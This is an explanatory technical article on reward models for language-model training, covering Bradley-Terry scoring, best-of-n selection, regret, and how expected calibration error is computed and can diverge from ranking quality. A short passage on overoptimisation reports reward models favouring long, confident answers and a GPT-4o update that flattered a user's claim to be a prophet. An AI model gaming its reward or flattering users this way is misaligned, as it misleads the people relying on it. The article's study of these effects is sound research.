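# Expected calibration error of reward models and the quality of the decisions made with their scores

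## How do reward scores become decisions, and what is regret?

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number meant to reflect how good the answer is. Developers of AI systems use these scores in place of human judgement because human ratings are too expensive to collect for every answer a language model produces. The language model that writes the answers is called the policy. Reward models are best known from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the method into three steps: training a language model that can follow a user's requests, collecting human preferences and training a reward model on them, and adjusting the language model so that its answers score higher.

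People use reward scores to decide which of several answers a user sees, or which behaviors training strengthens in the policy. Regret is the amount of quality lost in these decisions because of errors in the scores.

### From preference pairs to scores

Reward models are usually trained on comparisons, each with a prompt and two answers, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. The marks come from human annotators, automatic checks of correctness or another language model (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025, *RewardBench 2*). A reward model trained on such pairs is called a preference model. It is normally a language model with a small extra layer that turns its final internal state into one number.

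To get from comparisons to scores, developers rely on a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that every item has a hidden positive strength p, and that item i beats item j with probability p_i / (p_i + p_j). If one writes each strength as the exponential of a score, p = exp(r), the formula becomes

P(i beats j) = exp(r_i) / (exp(r_i) + exp(r_j)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−m)), where m = r_i − r_j.

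The margin m is the difference between the two scores. A margin of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a margin of 1 gives 73%, and a margin of 2 gives 88%.

Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For one pair the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

loss = −log P(chosen beats rejected) = log(1 + exp(−m)),

where m is now the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's score. A margin of 2 in the right direction costs 0.13. The same margin in the wrong direction costs 2.13, so confident mistakes are expensive. The loss also penalises too much confidence in the right direction. Suppose that annotators side with the first answer in 70% of a large group of similar pairs. The average loss over that group is lowest when the margin is log(0.7/0.3), about 0.85, which is exactly the margin that the formula converts into 70%.

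The formula uses only differences between scores. Adding a constant c to the scores of all answers to a prompt leaves the margin unchanged, since (r_i + c) − (r_j + c) = r_i − r_j. The probabilities and the loss also stay the same, so training on pairs doesn't determine the general level of the scores for each prompt. A raw score of 3.2 is therefore uninformative without the scores of other answers to the same prompt. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) points out that such a constant doesn't affect comparisons within a prompt but does matter when someone pools answers to different prompts, for instance to keep the best-scoring 30% of a training set.

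Tripling every score doesn't change the order of the answers, but it turns a margin of 1 into a margin of 3 and raises the implied probability from 73% to 95%. So two reward models can produce the same rankings but imply very different levels of confidence.

### Two ways of acting on the scores

The simpler use is best-of-n. The policy writes n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them all, and the system returns the answer with the highest score, leaving the policy unchanged. Malik and colleagues tested reward models this way with 16 answers per prompt. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used up to 60,000. As n grows, the choice depends more on the reward model's highest scores. At n = 64, the returned answer is in the top 1% of the policy's answers, as the reward model ranks them, nearly half the time.

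In reinforcement learning, the scores are the training signal. The policy answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and an update to the policy's weights makes high-scoring answers more likely. Most methods in use are policy-gradient methods, which raise or lower an answer's probability according to how far its score is above or below a baseline. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) usually gets that baseline from a second network trained to predict the reward, and it limits how much a single update can change the policy. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) draws several answers to the same prompt and uses their average score as the baseline, so it doesn't need a second network.

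Many training runs also subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting policy. The measure of drift is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two policies give every answer the same probability and grows as their probabilities diverge.

Best-of-n depends only on which answer scores highest. A policy-gradient update also depends on the size of the gaps between scores, at least before any normalisation, because an answer far above the baseline is reinforced more strongly than one just above it.

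### Golden reward, proxy reward and regret

Measuring lost quality requires a standard of true quality. The golden reward is the reward treated as the truth, and the proxy reward is the imperfect one used to choose answers or train a model. Outside the laboratory, the golden reward is roughly "what people would want on reflection", which nobody can compute, so experimenters use stand-ins. Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, on which they trained proxies of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They could then find the "true" quality of any answer by running the 6-billion-parameter model. The drawback is that this method measures regret against another reward model and treats that model's errors as truth.

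In mathematics and programming, a correctness check can serve instead, giving 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This is closer to the true reward but still imperfect. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, note that checks on mathematical answers usually ignore the intermediate steps and that unit tests for code are always incomplete.

For a single best-of-n choice, regret is the golden reward of the best answer available minus the golden reward of the answer chosen. Take four invented answers to one prompt:

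| Answer | Golden reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| B | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| D | 0.2 | −0.5 |

The proxy ranks B first, so the system returns B. The best answer was A, so the regret is 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2. Using the proxy was still better than picking an answer at random, which would have given an average golden reward of 0.55.

The example shows why regret is hard to predict from ranking accuracy, the share of pairs a proxy orders correctly. The four answers form six pairs, and the proxy orders five of them correctly, so its ranking accuracy is 83%. A second proxy whose only mistake was to swap C and D would have the same accuracy, but it would pick A and have no regret.

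The implied probabilities are no better a guide to regret. B's proxy score is 0.5 higher than A's, so the Bradley-Terry formula gives a 62% chance that B is the preferred answer. Tripling all the proxy scores raises that chance to 82%, and dividing them by ten lowers it to 51%. The system returns B in all three cases, so the regret stays at 0.2.

When the scores train a policy, the comparison is between whole policies. Write J(π) for the average golden reward of the answers that policy π gives. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, define the regret of a policy trained on a proxy as

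regret = (max J − J(π)) / (max J − min J),

where the maximum and minimum run over all policies within a fixed KL divergence of the starting policy. A value of 0 means that nothing was lost and 1 means that the policy is as bad as it could have become within that limit. Nobody can find the best possible policy in practice, so Wen and colleagues estimate the loss with a normalised drop ratio, which takes as its yardstick a policy trained with the same settings on the golden reward.

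Regret depends on the policy as well as the reward model. In the example, a very wrong score for a fifth answer would have done no harm if the policy never wrote that answer. Shang and colleagues proved that in policy-gradient training, wrong rewards for answers that the starting policy almost never gives have a negligible effect on the result. They also proved that some errors help. A mediocre answer that the policy gives often can hold up training for a long time, and a wrongly low reward for that answer helps the policy avoid this delay. The proofs cover a simplified policy with a single prompt, but experiments with real language models supported these findings. Malik and colleagues found that reward models built on a different base model from the policy's often gave poor results in PPO, even when they had top scores on the benchmark.

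### Overoptimisation

Selecting more strongly on an imperfect score can make the results worse. This problem is usually described by Goodhart's law, popularly stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2023) traces the law to a 1984 work by the economist Charles Goodhart. In reward modelling, the effect is called overoptimisation, where the proxy reward keeps rising while the golden reward levels off and then falls. Gao and colleagues were the first to measure it carefully. For best-of-n, they found that the gain in golden reward follows d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy and α and β are constants fitted to each proxy. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and then falls. With reinforcement learning, the gain rose and fell in a similar way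 but followed d(α − β log d). Larger proxies, and proxies trained on more comparisons, reached higher golden rewards.

Part of the explanation is that choosing the highest score also selects for luck. If the proxy reward equals the golden reward plus independent noise, the answer with the highest proxy score is likely to be good and to have favourable noise. When quality and noise are both normally distributed with equal variance, half of the apparent gain is noise. Noise of this kind slows the rise in the golden reward but never makes it fall. Gao and colleagues did observe falls, so the errors of real reward models must have some other shape or favour particular features of an answer. Lambert mentions long, confident-sounding answers that score well without being more helpful. He also describes the April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o model, after which the model warmly endorsed a user's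 claim to be both "god" and a "prophet". Preference data that give too much weight to being supportive can reinforce such behaviour.

It is less clear how often best-of-n gets worse as n grows. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, examined public collections with 32 answers per prompt and found that this was rare and confined to code generation. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) used 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairings of a problem with a model. Accuracy fell in some settings as n grew, and the gap to a perfect selector often widened. The number of answers probably explains some of the difference between the two papers, because 32 answers cannot show what happens at a thousand. A widening gap is a milder failure than falling accuracy, because regret can grow while the chosen answers improve, if the best available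 answer improves faster.

### The search for a cheap test

Measuring regret directly is slow and expensive. It requires generating many answers or running a full training job for each candidate reward model, then judging the results by a trusted standard. Malik and colleagues say a benchmark should predict how well a reward model will perform in use and so save that expense.

The standard quick test of a reward model is its ranking accuracy on a fixed set of labelled examples, and it works moderately well. Across 113 reward models, accuracy on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with the quality of best-of-16 selection. Malik and colleagues trained policies using PPO with 17 reward models, and there accuracy gave only a rough signal of the results. Wen and colleagues found that reward models with similar accuracy can lead to quite different regret, as the two proxies in the example did, so there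 is room for a better predictor.

Calibration is one property that might go with low regret. A preference model is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 70% of the pairs to which it gives 70% turn out as predicted. Expected calibration error (ECE) summarises the mismatch in one number. The Bradley-Terry formula already turns scores into probabilities, the training loss already pulls those probabilities towards observed frequencies, and a calibrated model seems a safer basis for decisions. However, multiplying all the scores by the same positive number other than 1 changes every probability except 50%, but doesn't change any best-of-n choice. It takes both experiments and theory to determine whether low ECE still goes with low regret, and for which uses of the scores we should expect it to.

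## How is expected calibration error computed for a preference model?

Some of the earliest measures of how well predicted probabilities match observed frequencies came from weather forecasting. In a 1950 paper in the *Monthly Weather Review*, Glenn Brier proposed scoring probability forecasts by the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, with rain counting as 1 and no rain as 0. The Brier score doesn't isolate calibration because it improves with both calibration and sharpness, which is how far the forecasts are from an uninformative value.

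A reliability diagram shows how well calibrated a set of forecasts is. The forecasts are grouped by similar probability, and each group's observed frequency is plotted against its average forecast. Calibrated forecasts lie on the diagonal. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, trace these diagrams to Morris DeGroot and Stephen Fienberg's 1983 paper on comparing forecasters. They also note that the diagram doesn't show how many forecasts are in each group, so a point far from the diagonal may represent three forecasts or three thousand.

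ECE reduces the diagram to one number, taking group sizes into account. Mahdi Pakdaman Naeini, Gregory Cooper and Milos Hauskrecht introduced it in 2015. Two years later, Guo and colleagues used it to show that modern neural networks were poorly calibrated. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, an older network with five layers had an ECE of 4.9%, while a more accurate network with 110 layers had an ECE of 16.5% because its confidence was much higher than its accuracy. They attribute this partly to the training loss, which a network can still lower by becoming more confident after it classifies nearly all its training examples correctly. The Bradley-Terry loss has the same logarithmic form, so preference models have the same problem. If the data contain one recorded choice per pair and the model has memorised those choices, widening the margin between the two scores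 always lowers the loss.

### From margins to a single number

The same method works for a preference model, with pairs of answers in place of days. A finite test set rarely contains two pairs with exactly the same predicted probability, so the usual estimate groups nearby probabilities into bins:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |f_b − c_b|,

where the sum runs over the bins, n is the number of pairs, n_b the number in bin b, c_b their average predicted probability and f_b the observed frequency. The calculation has five steps.

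1. Score both answers and subtract the lower score from the higher one. For B and A in the earlier four-answer example, the margin is 0.5.
2. Convert the margin into a probability with the Bradley-Terry formula, here 62%. This is the model's confidence in the higher-scoring answer.
3. Put the pair into a bin with other pairs of similar confidence, for example 60% to 70%.
4. In each bin, find the share of pairs in which annotators chose the higher-scoring answer. The gap is the absolute difference between this share and the average confidence.
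5. Multiply each gap by the bin's share of all pairs, and add up the results.

Take 100 invented pairs that fall into three bins:

| Confidence | Margin | Pairs | Right | Observed frequency | Gap | Gap × share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 50 | 30 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.80 | 1.39 | 30 | 21 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 0.95 | 2.94 | 20 | 16 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.03 |

The ECE is 0.06. The model ordered 67 of the 100 pairs correctly, for a ranking accuracy of 0.67. On a reliability diagram, the first point would lie on the diagonal and the other two below it, which indicates that the model is overconfident when its margins are large. Naeini and colleagues also defined a maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin, which is 0.15 here. The maximum is more useful to someone who acts only on very confident predictions, because ECE gives little weight to a bin with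 few pairs.

### The trap in preference data

Preference datasets usually store the chosen answer first and the rejected answer second. If ECE is computed in this order from the probability that the first answer wins, every label is 1, meaning that the first answer won, and the observed frequency in every bin is 100%. The computed ECE is then 1 minus the average probability given to the chosen answers. For the 100 pairs above, it is 0.40 instead of 0.06. Even a perfectly calibrated model with the same confidences would get 0.355, and a model can get zero only by giving every chosen answer a probability of 1.

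*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) explains this problem in terms of accuracy. When pairs are binned by the probability the model gives the chosen answer, any pair above 50% is ordered correctly by definition. Every bin above 50% therefore has an accuracy of 100%, and every bin below has an accuracy of 0%, however reliable the model is.

One fix is to fold the probabilities, which means taking the larger of p and 1 − p as the confidence and counting the pair as right if annotators chose the answer with the higher score. The five steps above already do this. Shen and colleagues found folding in a 2023 paper by Ben Pikus and colleagues, the only earlier work they knew of on the calibration of reward models, although Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving had measured the ECE of reward models in 2022. Folded confidences run only from 0.5 to 1, so half the bins stay empty if ten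 are spread evenly from 0 to 1, as *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2025) points out.

To fix this, Shen and colleagues propose adding each pair a second time in reverse order. The first copy has the chosen answer first and the label 1, and the second has the rejected answer first and the label 0. The 100 pairs become 200 entries, and each bin gains a mirror image. The bin at 0.80 still holds 30 entries, 21 of them with the label 1. Its mirror image at 0.20 also holds 30 entries, 9 of them with the label 1. Both bins have a gap of 0.10. Each of the other bins also has the same gap as its mirror image, so the ECE remains 0.06.

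Reversing makes the diagram cover the full range from 0 to 1 and makes it symmetric around its centre. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, uses this method and explains how to read the diagram. An overconfident model's curve is flatter than the diagonal, lying above it on the left and below it on the right, while an underconfident model's curve is S-shaped.

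The two repairs, which Shen and colleagues describe as equivalent, can give different ECEs depending on where the bins lie. Suppose a model orders every pair wrongly by a margin of 0.04, so that it gives each chosen answer 49% and each rejected answer 51%. With folding, the confidence is 0.51 and the accuracy is 0, so the ECE is 0.51. The other repair adds a reversed copy of each pair. With 15 equal-width bins, the number that Guo and colleagues used for image classifiers, the middle bin runs from 0.467 to 0.533 and contains both copies of every pair. Their average prediction is 0.50 and half of their labels are 1, so the ECE is exactly 0.

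This happens in any symmetric bin around 0.5, because each pair puts p and 1 − p into the bin along with one label of each kind. With 15 bins, all pairs with margins below about 0.13 add nothing to the error. These pairs can make up a large part of a test set, since *RewardUQ* found that the probabilities of smaller models cluster around 0.5. An even number of equal bins puts a boundary at 0.5 and removes the problem. In the example, the two copies then fall into separate bins and the ECE is 0.51 again.

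Another limitation, which Shen and colleagues mention, is that a model can reach zero ECE by always predicting the average label, however the bins are chosen. On a set that contains both orders of every pair, that average is 0.5, so a model that gives all answers the same score is perfectly calibrated. This helps to explain why Shen and colleagues' reward models had a lower ECE after training on partly corrupted labels, which pushed the probabilities towards 0.5.

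### Calibration over more than two answers

Best-of-n chooses from a whole set of answers, so one may want to know how likely each answer is to be the best of the set. The Plackett-Luce model extends the Bradley-Terry formula to this case:

P(answer i is best) = exp(r_i) / (exp(r_1) + ... + exp(r_n)).

With two answers, the softmax gives the same probabilities as the Bradley-Terry model. For the four answers with scores of 1.1, 1.6, 0.3 and −0.5, it gives A 30%, B 50%, C 14% and D 6%.

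Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, used these probabilities to compute a top-1 ECE for reward models on RewardBench 2, the benchmark of Malik and colleagues. They kept the categories in which each prompt has four answers and exactly one is correct. Every prompt adds four predictions to a common pool. If A were the correct answer in the example, the pool would gain a prediction of 30% that came true and predictions of 50%, 14% and 6% that did not. They then sorted the pool into ten equal bins and compared averages with frequencies, as in the pairwise case. (The formula in their appendix divides raw scores by their sum. Bradley-Terry scores can be negative, so one has to take exponentials first, as they do for other ranking models in the same paper.)

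A low top-1 ECE becomes less informative as the number of answers, n, grows. The predictions for one prompt add up to 1, and so do the outcomes, so both average 1/n over the pool and the pooled ECE cannot exceed 2/n. This limit is 0.5 for four answers, 0.125 for 16 and about 0.03 for 64, even for a model that is always certain of a wrong answer. Thies and colleagues observed a similar effect with complete rankings. The number of possible orders rises so fast that almost every probability is tiny, and the ECE is close to zero however poor the model is. They advise starting with pairs, where an ECE above 0.1 already rules out good calibration on longer rankings.

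That advice is based on a hierarchy of calibration definitions. The strongest, full-rank calibration, requires that, among all prompts for which the model predicts the same distribution over complete rankings, each ranking occurs as often as predicted. Thies and colleagues proved that full-rank calibration implies both calibration on pairs and calibration on the top answer, but that neither of these implies the other or full-rank calibration.

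In their counterexample for pairs, all six orders of three answers are equally likely. The model gives probability 1/3 to the order 1-2-3, 1/3 to 3-2-1, and 1/12 to each of the other four. Every pairwise probability is then 1/2, which is correct. But summing the probabilities of the orders that begin with each answer gives top-1 probabilities of 5/12, 1/6 and 5/12, when each should be 1/3.

A reward model with one score per answer couldn't make this mistake, because pairwise probabilities of 1/2 force all three scores to be equal, but it could make the opposite one. Suppose annotators fall largely into two camps with opposite tastes, so that their rankings follow the lopsided distribution in the counterexample. A model with three equal scores gives the correct probability for every pair. It also gives the middle answer a 1/3 chance of being the favourite, but annotators put it first only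 1/6 of the time. Pooling would hide this error, because all three predictions of 1/3 go into one bin, where the observed frequencies of 5/12, 1/6 and 5/12 also average 1/3.

The same kind of averaging accounts for the general difference between strong and weak calibration, which Thies and colleagues illustrate with weather forecasts. Suppose the forecast is 60% sun, 30% rain and 10% snow on half of days, and 40% sun, 30% rain and 30% snow on the other half. If it rains on 20% of the first kind of day and 40% of the second, it rains on 30% of days overall. The rain forecasts therefore pass a test that pools all days with the same forecast chance of rain, although they are wrong for each kind of day. Ordinary ECE pools predictions in the same way, so a reward model can have a low ECE while being overconfident about code and underconfident about poetry, provided that the errors cancel among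 pairs with the same predicted probability.

### Verifiers

A verifier takes one answer and returns the probability that it is correct, so Guo and colleagues' definition of confidence as a "probability of correctness" applies directly. We group the answers into bins by the verifier's output and compare each bin's average output with the share of its answers that pass the check. If the verifier is well calibrated, about 90% of the answers it scores at 90% should pass. Because the answers aren't paired, their order can't be wrong and no folding or reversing is needed.

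But a verifier's output has an absolute meaning that a preference model's scores lack. Adding a constant to every preference score for a prompt doesn't change the margins, so it doesn't affect the pairwise or top-1 ECE. If a verifier converts a score to a probability with the same S-shaped function, 1/(1 + exp(−score)), adding a constant changes every probability. For example, adding 1 raises a 50% chance of correctness to 73%. A preference model's scores can be well calibrated for comparisons even though a developer can't tell from them whether the best answer is good.

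### What is the model calibrated to?

A low ECE means only that the model's predicted probabilities match the frequencies in the labels used to compute it. For pairwise ECE, those labels are often the choices of human annotators, who frequently disagree. Shen and colleagues cite a 73% agreement rate between annotators who compared answers to general instructions. A model calibrated to such labels predicts how people will choose, including their mistakes and differences in taste.

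In experiments, a golden reward can supply the labels. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) does this with simulated control tasks, where the environment provides a true reward. The paper draws each label at random with the Bradley-Terry probability computed from that reward, then measures pairwise ECE with ten bins. Because the label noise follows this known rule, a calibrated model matches the golden reward's probabilities. The label 1 could instead be assigned to whichever answer has the higher golden reward, with no noise. A calibrated probability would then express only how often the reward model gets the order wrong.

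A reward model's ECE depends on which labels are used to compute it. Suppose one answer in each pair is truly better and annotators choose it 70% of the time. A reward model that assigns the better answer a 70% probability in every pair has an ECE of zero against the annotators' choices. Its ECE against noise-free golden labels is 0.30, because it is right every time but only 70% confident. Regret is defined by the golden reward, so an ECE computed from annotators' choices measures calibration to different preferences from those that determine regret.

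Verifiers are usually evaluated against answers that have been checked for correctness, and the top-1 ECE of Thies and colleagues also relies on a benchmark that marks one answer as correct. These labels have less random noise than human preferences, but they can be systematically wrong. For example, incomplete unit tests can accept faulty code, and a verifier trained and tested on them will look calibrated while overestimating how often the code works.

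### Bins and small samples

The binned formula estimates the average distance between each predicted probability and the true frequency at that probability, a quantity defined without bins. Grouping predictions introduces two errors, one that raises the estimate and one that lowers it.

Wide bins hide miscalibration because, as *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) notes, opposite errors inside a bin can cancel. Suppose that half of the pairs have a confidence of 0.6, the other half have 0.8, and the model is right 70% of the time in both halves. The ECE is 0.10 with separate bins but zero with a single bin, where the average confidence and the accuracy are both 0.70. *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (2026) proves that, with unlimited data, binning never increases the measured calibration error.

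With limited data, chance pushes the estimate up. Even a perfectly calibrated model rarely gets exactly 24 of 30 pairs right at a confidence of 0.80, and since the formula uses absolute gaps, a shortfall in one bin can't offset a surplus in another. Under the binomial distribution, a perfectly calibrated model with 50, 30 and 20 pairs at the three confidences above would have an average ECE of 0.052. The 0.06 observed for the 100 pairs above is therefore hardly any evidence of miscalibration. With 10,000 pairs in the same proportions, that average falls to about 0.005, and an ECE of 0.06 would be clear evidence. Adding the reversed pairs doesn't help, because they double the number of entries without adding any new judgements.

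More bins increase the noise because each one holds fewer pairs. *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* shows that, once the bins are fine enough to reveal a given miscalibration, quadrupling their number halves the signal-to-noise ratio of a test for it. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) finds that, for a version of ECE with squared gaps, the bias from small samples becomes negligible only if the number of bins grows more slowly than the sample. It cites a 2024 proposal by Futami and Fujisawa to let the number of bins grow with the cube root of the sample size.

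The position of the bin boundaries also affects the ECE. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) asked a language model, GPT-5.2, to state its confidence in its answers to MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Going from 10 to 20 bins changed the ECE by up to about 13% of its value. The model mostly gave round numbers such as 90, 95 and 100, so a small shift in a boundary moved many answers to a different bin. Reward margins vary continuously, so this should affect them less, but many can still cluster in one part of the range.

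One remedy is to use bins with equal numbers of pairs. Pavlovic (2025), in *Understanding Model Calibration*, reports evidence that these have a lower bias than bins of equal width, although some researchers have found that such adaptive methods can rank models inconsistently. Instead of binning, *V-ECE* (2026) trains a classifier to estimate the true frequency at each predicted probability, then uses this estimate to measure the error on other data. For ordinary ECE, the classifier only has to determine whether each prediction is too high or too low. In the 100-pair example, no bin's confidence is too low, so the ECE is the average confidence of 0.73 minus the accuracy of 0.67.

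These choices make published values hard to compare. A model with an ECE of 0.05, computed from ten bins and 500 pairs, may be better calibrated than a model with an ECE of 0.04 on another test set, or the difference may be due to chance. Comparisons between reward models are safest when they use the same pairs, bins and labels.

### Bounds on the probabilities

Some reward models return a range for each score to show the uncertainty due to limited training data. *RewardUQ* extends ECE to these ranges. Suppose that B's score is 1.6 ± 0.3 and A's is 1.1 ± 0.3. B's margin over A could be as small as 1.3 − 1.4 = −0.1 or as large as 1.9 − 0.8 = 1.1. The Bradley-Terry formula converts these limits into probabilities of 48% and 75% that B is preferred, with a central estimate of 62%.

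A bound is wrong only if the observed frequency lies beyond it. The expected lower calibration error therefore sorts pairs into bins by their lower bounds and counts a gap only in bins where the average lower bound is above the observed frequency. If the frequency in a bin is 0.70, an average lower bound of 0.75 gives a gap of 0.05, and an average of 0.65 gives a gap of zero. The expected upper calibration error does the same for upper bounds that are too low. The two errors are equal on a dataset that contains every pair in both orders, because a lower bound of 48% for "B beats A" is also an upper bound of 52% for "A beats B". *RewardUQ* therefore reports one figure, the expected bound calibration error.

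Bounds of 0% and 100% on every pair would never be wrong, so this error needs a companion measure that penalises vagueness. *RewardUQ* calls a prediction confident when the score ranges of the two answers don't overlap, and combines confidence with correctness in a ranking score:

RS = CT / (T + αF) − CF / (F + αT).

Here T and F are the numbers of pairs the model orders correctly and wrongly, and CT and CF are the numbers of confident predictions in each group. With α = 0, the score is the share of correct predictions that are confident minus the share of wrong predictions that are confident, so it ignores ranking accuracy. With α = 1, it is the number of confident correct predictions minus the number of confident errors, divided by the number of pairs. The experiments used α = 0.2. At that value, if a model orders 100 pairs correctly and 10 wrongly, and 40 of the correct predictions and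 2 of the wrong ones are confident, its score is 40/102 − 2/30, or about 0.33.

To choose training settings, the researchers set upper limits of 0.05 for ECE and 0.01 for the bound error, then picked the settings within those limits that had the highest ranking score, which reflects how often a model is confident and right. On RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, most of the resulting models had an ECE below 0.10 and a bound error below 0.04. The researchers chose not to train a policy with the scores, so they didn't measure whether better values on these metrics lead to lower regret.

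## Can calibration and ranking ability come apart?

A reward model can rank every answer correctly even when its scores imply badly wrong probabilities. It can also have an ECE of zero and rank answers no better than chance.

### Right order, wrong probabilities

Suppose a developer replaces every score r with g(r), where g is any strictly increasing function. Higher scores stay higher and tied scores stay tied, so best-of-n returns the same answer as before. Its regret is therefore unchanged for every prompt and every n. Gui and colleagues likewise state that best-of-n depends on the scores only through each answer's rank among the answers to its prompt.

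The word "strictly" matters because a transformation that creates ties can change which answer the system chooses. If a developer caps all scores at 1, A and B from the four-answer example tie at the top, and the system has to choose between them at random. Here the tie happens to reduce the expected regret from 0.2 to 0.1.

ECE has no such invariance. The 100 invented pairs from the previous section had margins of 0.41, 1.39 and 2.94, and the model ordered 67 of them correctly. Multiplying all the scores by a constant multiplies the margins by the same constant:

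| Scores multiplied by | Confidence in the three groups | ECE | Ranking accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.51, 0.53, 0.57 | 0.140 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.55, 0.67, 0.81 | 0.037 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.60, 0.80, 0.95 | 0.060 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.69, 0.94, 0.997 | 0.158 | 0.67 |

All four versions make identical choices. Halving the scores removes most of the overconfidence, while dividing them by ten makes the model badly underconfident.

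As the multiplier grows further, every confidence approaches 1 and the ECE approaches the model's error rate, here 0.33. If several reward models are all this overconfident, the ones with lower ECE will be the ones that make fewer mistakes, so ECE will appear to track ranking ability only because it nearly equals the error rate.

Nonlinear increasing functions can distort the probabilities more unevenly. In the four-answer example, A scores 0.8 higher than C, and C scores 0.8 higher than D, so the Bradley-Terry formula gives both pairs 69%. Replacing each score r with exp(r) changes these probabilities to 84% for the first pair and 68% for the second, but keeps the four answers in the same order.

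Ordinary training can also improve a model's accuracy while worsening its calibration. Guo and colleagues trained a 110-layer image classifier on CIFAR-100. Late in training, its log loss on test images rose, a sign of growing overconfidence, while its classification error fell from 29% to 27%. They concluded that the gain in accuracy came with worse probability estimates.

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, use the invariance to argue that a reward model only has to preserve the order of the true rewards, a property they call order consistency. They add that calibrated probabilities may be harder to achieve than accuracy. As an alternative to the Bradley-Terry loss, they propose training an ordinary classifier to predict whether each answer, taken separately, won or lost, and using its raw output as the score. The argument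 is sound for best-of-n and other methods that only compare scores, but weaker for policy-gradient training, where the size of the gaps between scores also matters.

### Temperature scaling

Multiplying all scores by a constant is a standard calibration method called temperature scaling. The developer divides every score by a positive number T, the temperature, so that a margin m gives the probability 1/(1 + exp(−m/T)). A temperature above 1 moves all probabilities towards 50%, and one below 1 moves them away. The developer chooses the T that minimises log loss on labelled pairs not used in training.

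For the 100 pairs, the best temperature is about 1.85, which lowers the ECE from 0.060 to 0.035. Some error remains because a single temperature can't close the different gaps between confidence and accuracy in all three groups. It leaves the first two groups slightly underconfident and the third slightly overconfident.

The method often works better than this on real classifiers. Guo and colleagues reduced the ECE of their 110-layer network from 16.5% to 1.3% with one fitted temperature, without changing any predictions. A more flexible correction, which replaced each category's score with a fitted combination of all the scores, overfitted the small calibration set and raised the ECE to 25.5%.

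Guo and colleagues knew of no earlier use of the method for calibration. In *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, Mattei and Loureiro (2026) trace it to the statistician David Cox, who in 1958 fitted the multiplier 1/T to test whether a set of probabilities was calibrated. In Cox's words, a fitted multiplier below 1, such as the 0.54 for the 100 pairs, means that the "probabilities vary too much". Mattei and Loureiro also warn about small calibration sets. If the model orders every pair in the set correctly, a larger multiplier always lowers the loss, so the fit pushes the confidence towards 100%.

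The proof above compares answers to the same prompt, so it still holds if each prompt has its own temperature or other increasing function. In classification, *Sample-dependent Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Improved Calibration* (2022) shows that temperature never affects the predicted class, and uses this to set a separate temperature for each input.

The proof fails if the transformation differs between answers to the same prompt. Suppose a developer decides that long answers get inflated scores and therefore halves the score of B, the only long answer of the four. B falls from 1.6 to 0.8, A wins with 1.1, and the regret drops from 0.2 to zero. More generally, Mattei and Loureiro proved that a linear correction changes the top choice for some set of scores unless it multiplies every score by the same positive number and adds the same amount to each.

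Dividing scores by different amounts also causes a problem in preference models because their scores have no fixed zero. Halving B's score of 1.6 gives 0.8, which is below A's 1.1. If the developer first subtracts 2 from all four scores, no margin changes, but halving B's score now moves it from −0.4 to −0.2, further above A's −0.9, and B wins. It therefore makes more sense to correct individual answers by adding or subtracting an amount. For instance, if B's score is 1.6 ± 0.9 and A's is 1.1 ± 0.3, a cautious system could compare the lower ends, 0.7 and 0.8, and return A.

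Corrections like these can reduce regret because they use extra information, such as an answer's length or the uncertainty of its score. Scaling every score by a single temperature adds no such information, so it can't improve a best-of-n choice even though it lowers ECE.

### Good calibration, poor order

A model can also be well calibrated but unable to rank answers. The simplest example is the model from the previous section that gives every answer the same score. Its ECE is zero, but best-of-n with its scores is a random choice. For the four answers, the expected regret is 0.9 − 0.55 = 0.35, worse than the 0.2 from the imperfect proxy.

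Between this model and a perfect one, accuracy depends on sharpness. Let p be the probability that a model gives to the first answer of a pair, so that its confidence in the higher-scoring answer is max(p, 1 − p). If the model is perfectly calibrated, a share c of the pairs with confidence c are in the right order. Averaging over all levels of confidence gives

accuracy = Σ_c P(confidence = c) × c = average of max(p, 1 − p) = 0.5 + average of |p − 0.5|.

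The last term is the sharpness, the average distance from 0.5. A model with a confidence of 0.55 on every pair and an accuracy of 55% has an ECE of zero, and so does a model with a confidence of 0.9 on every pair and an accuracy of 90%.

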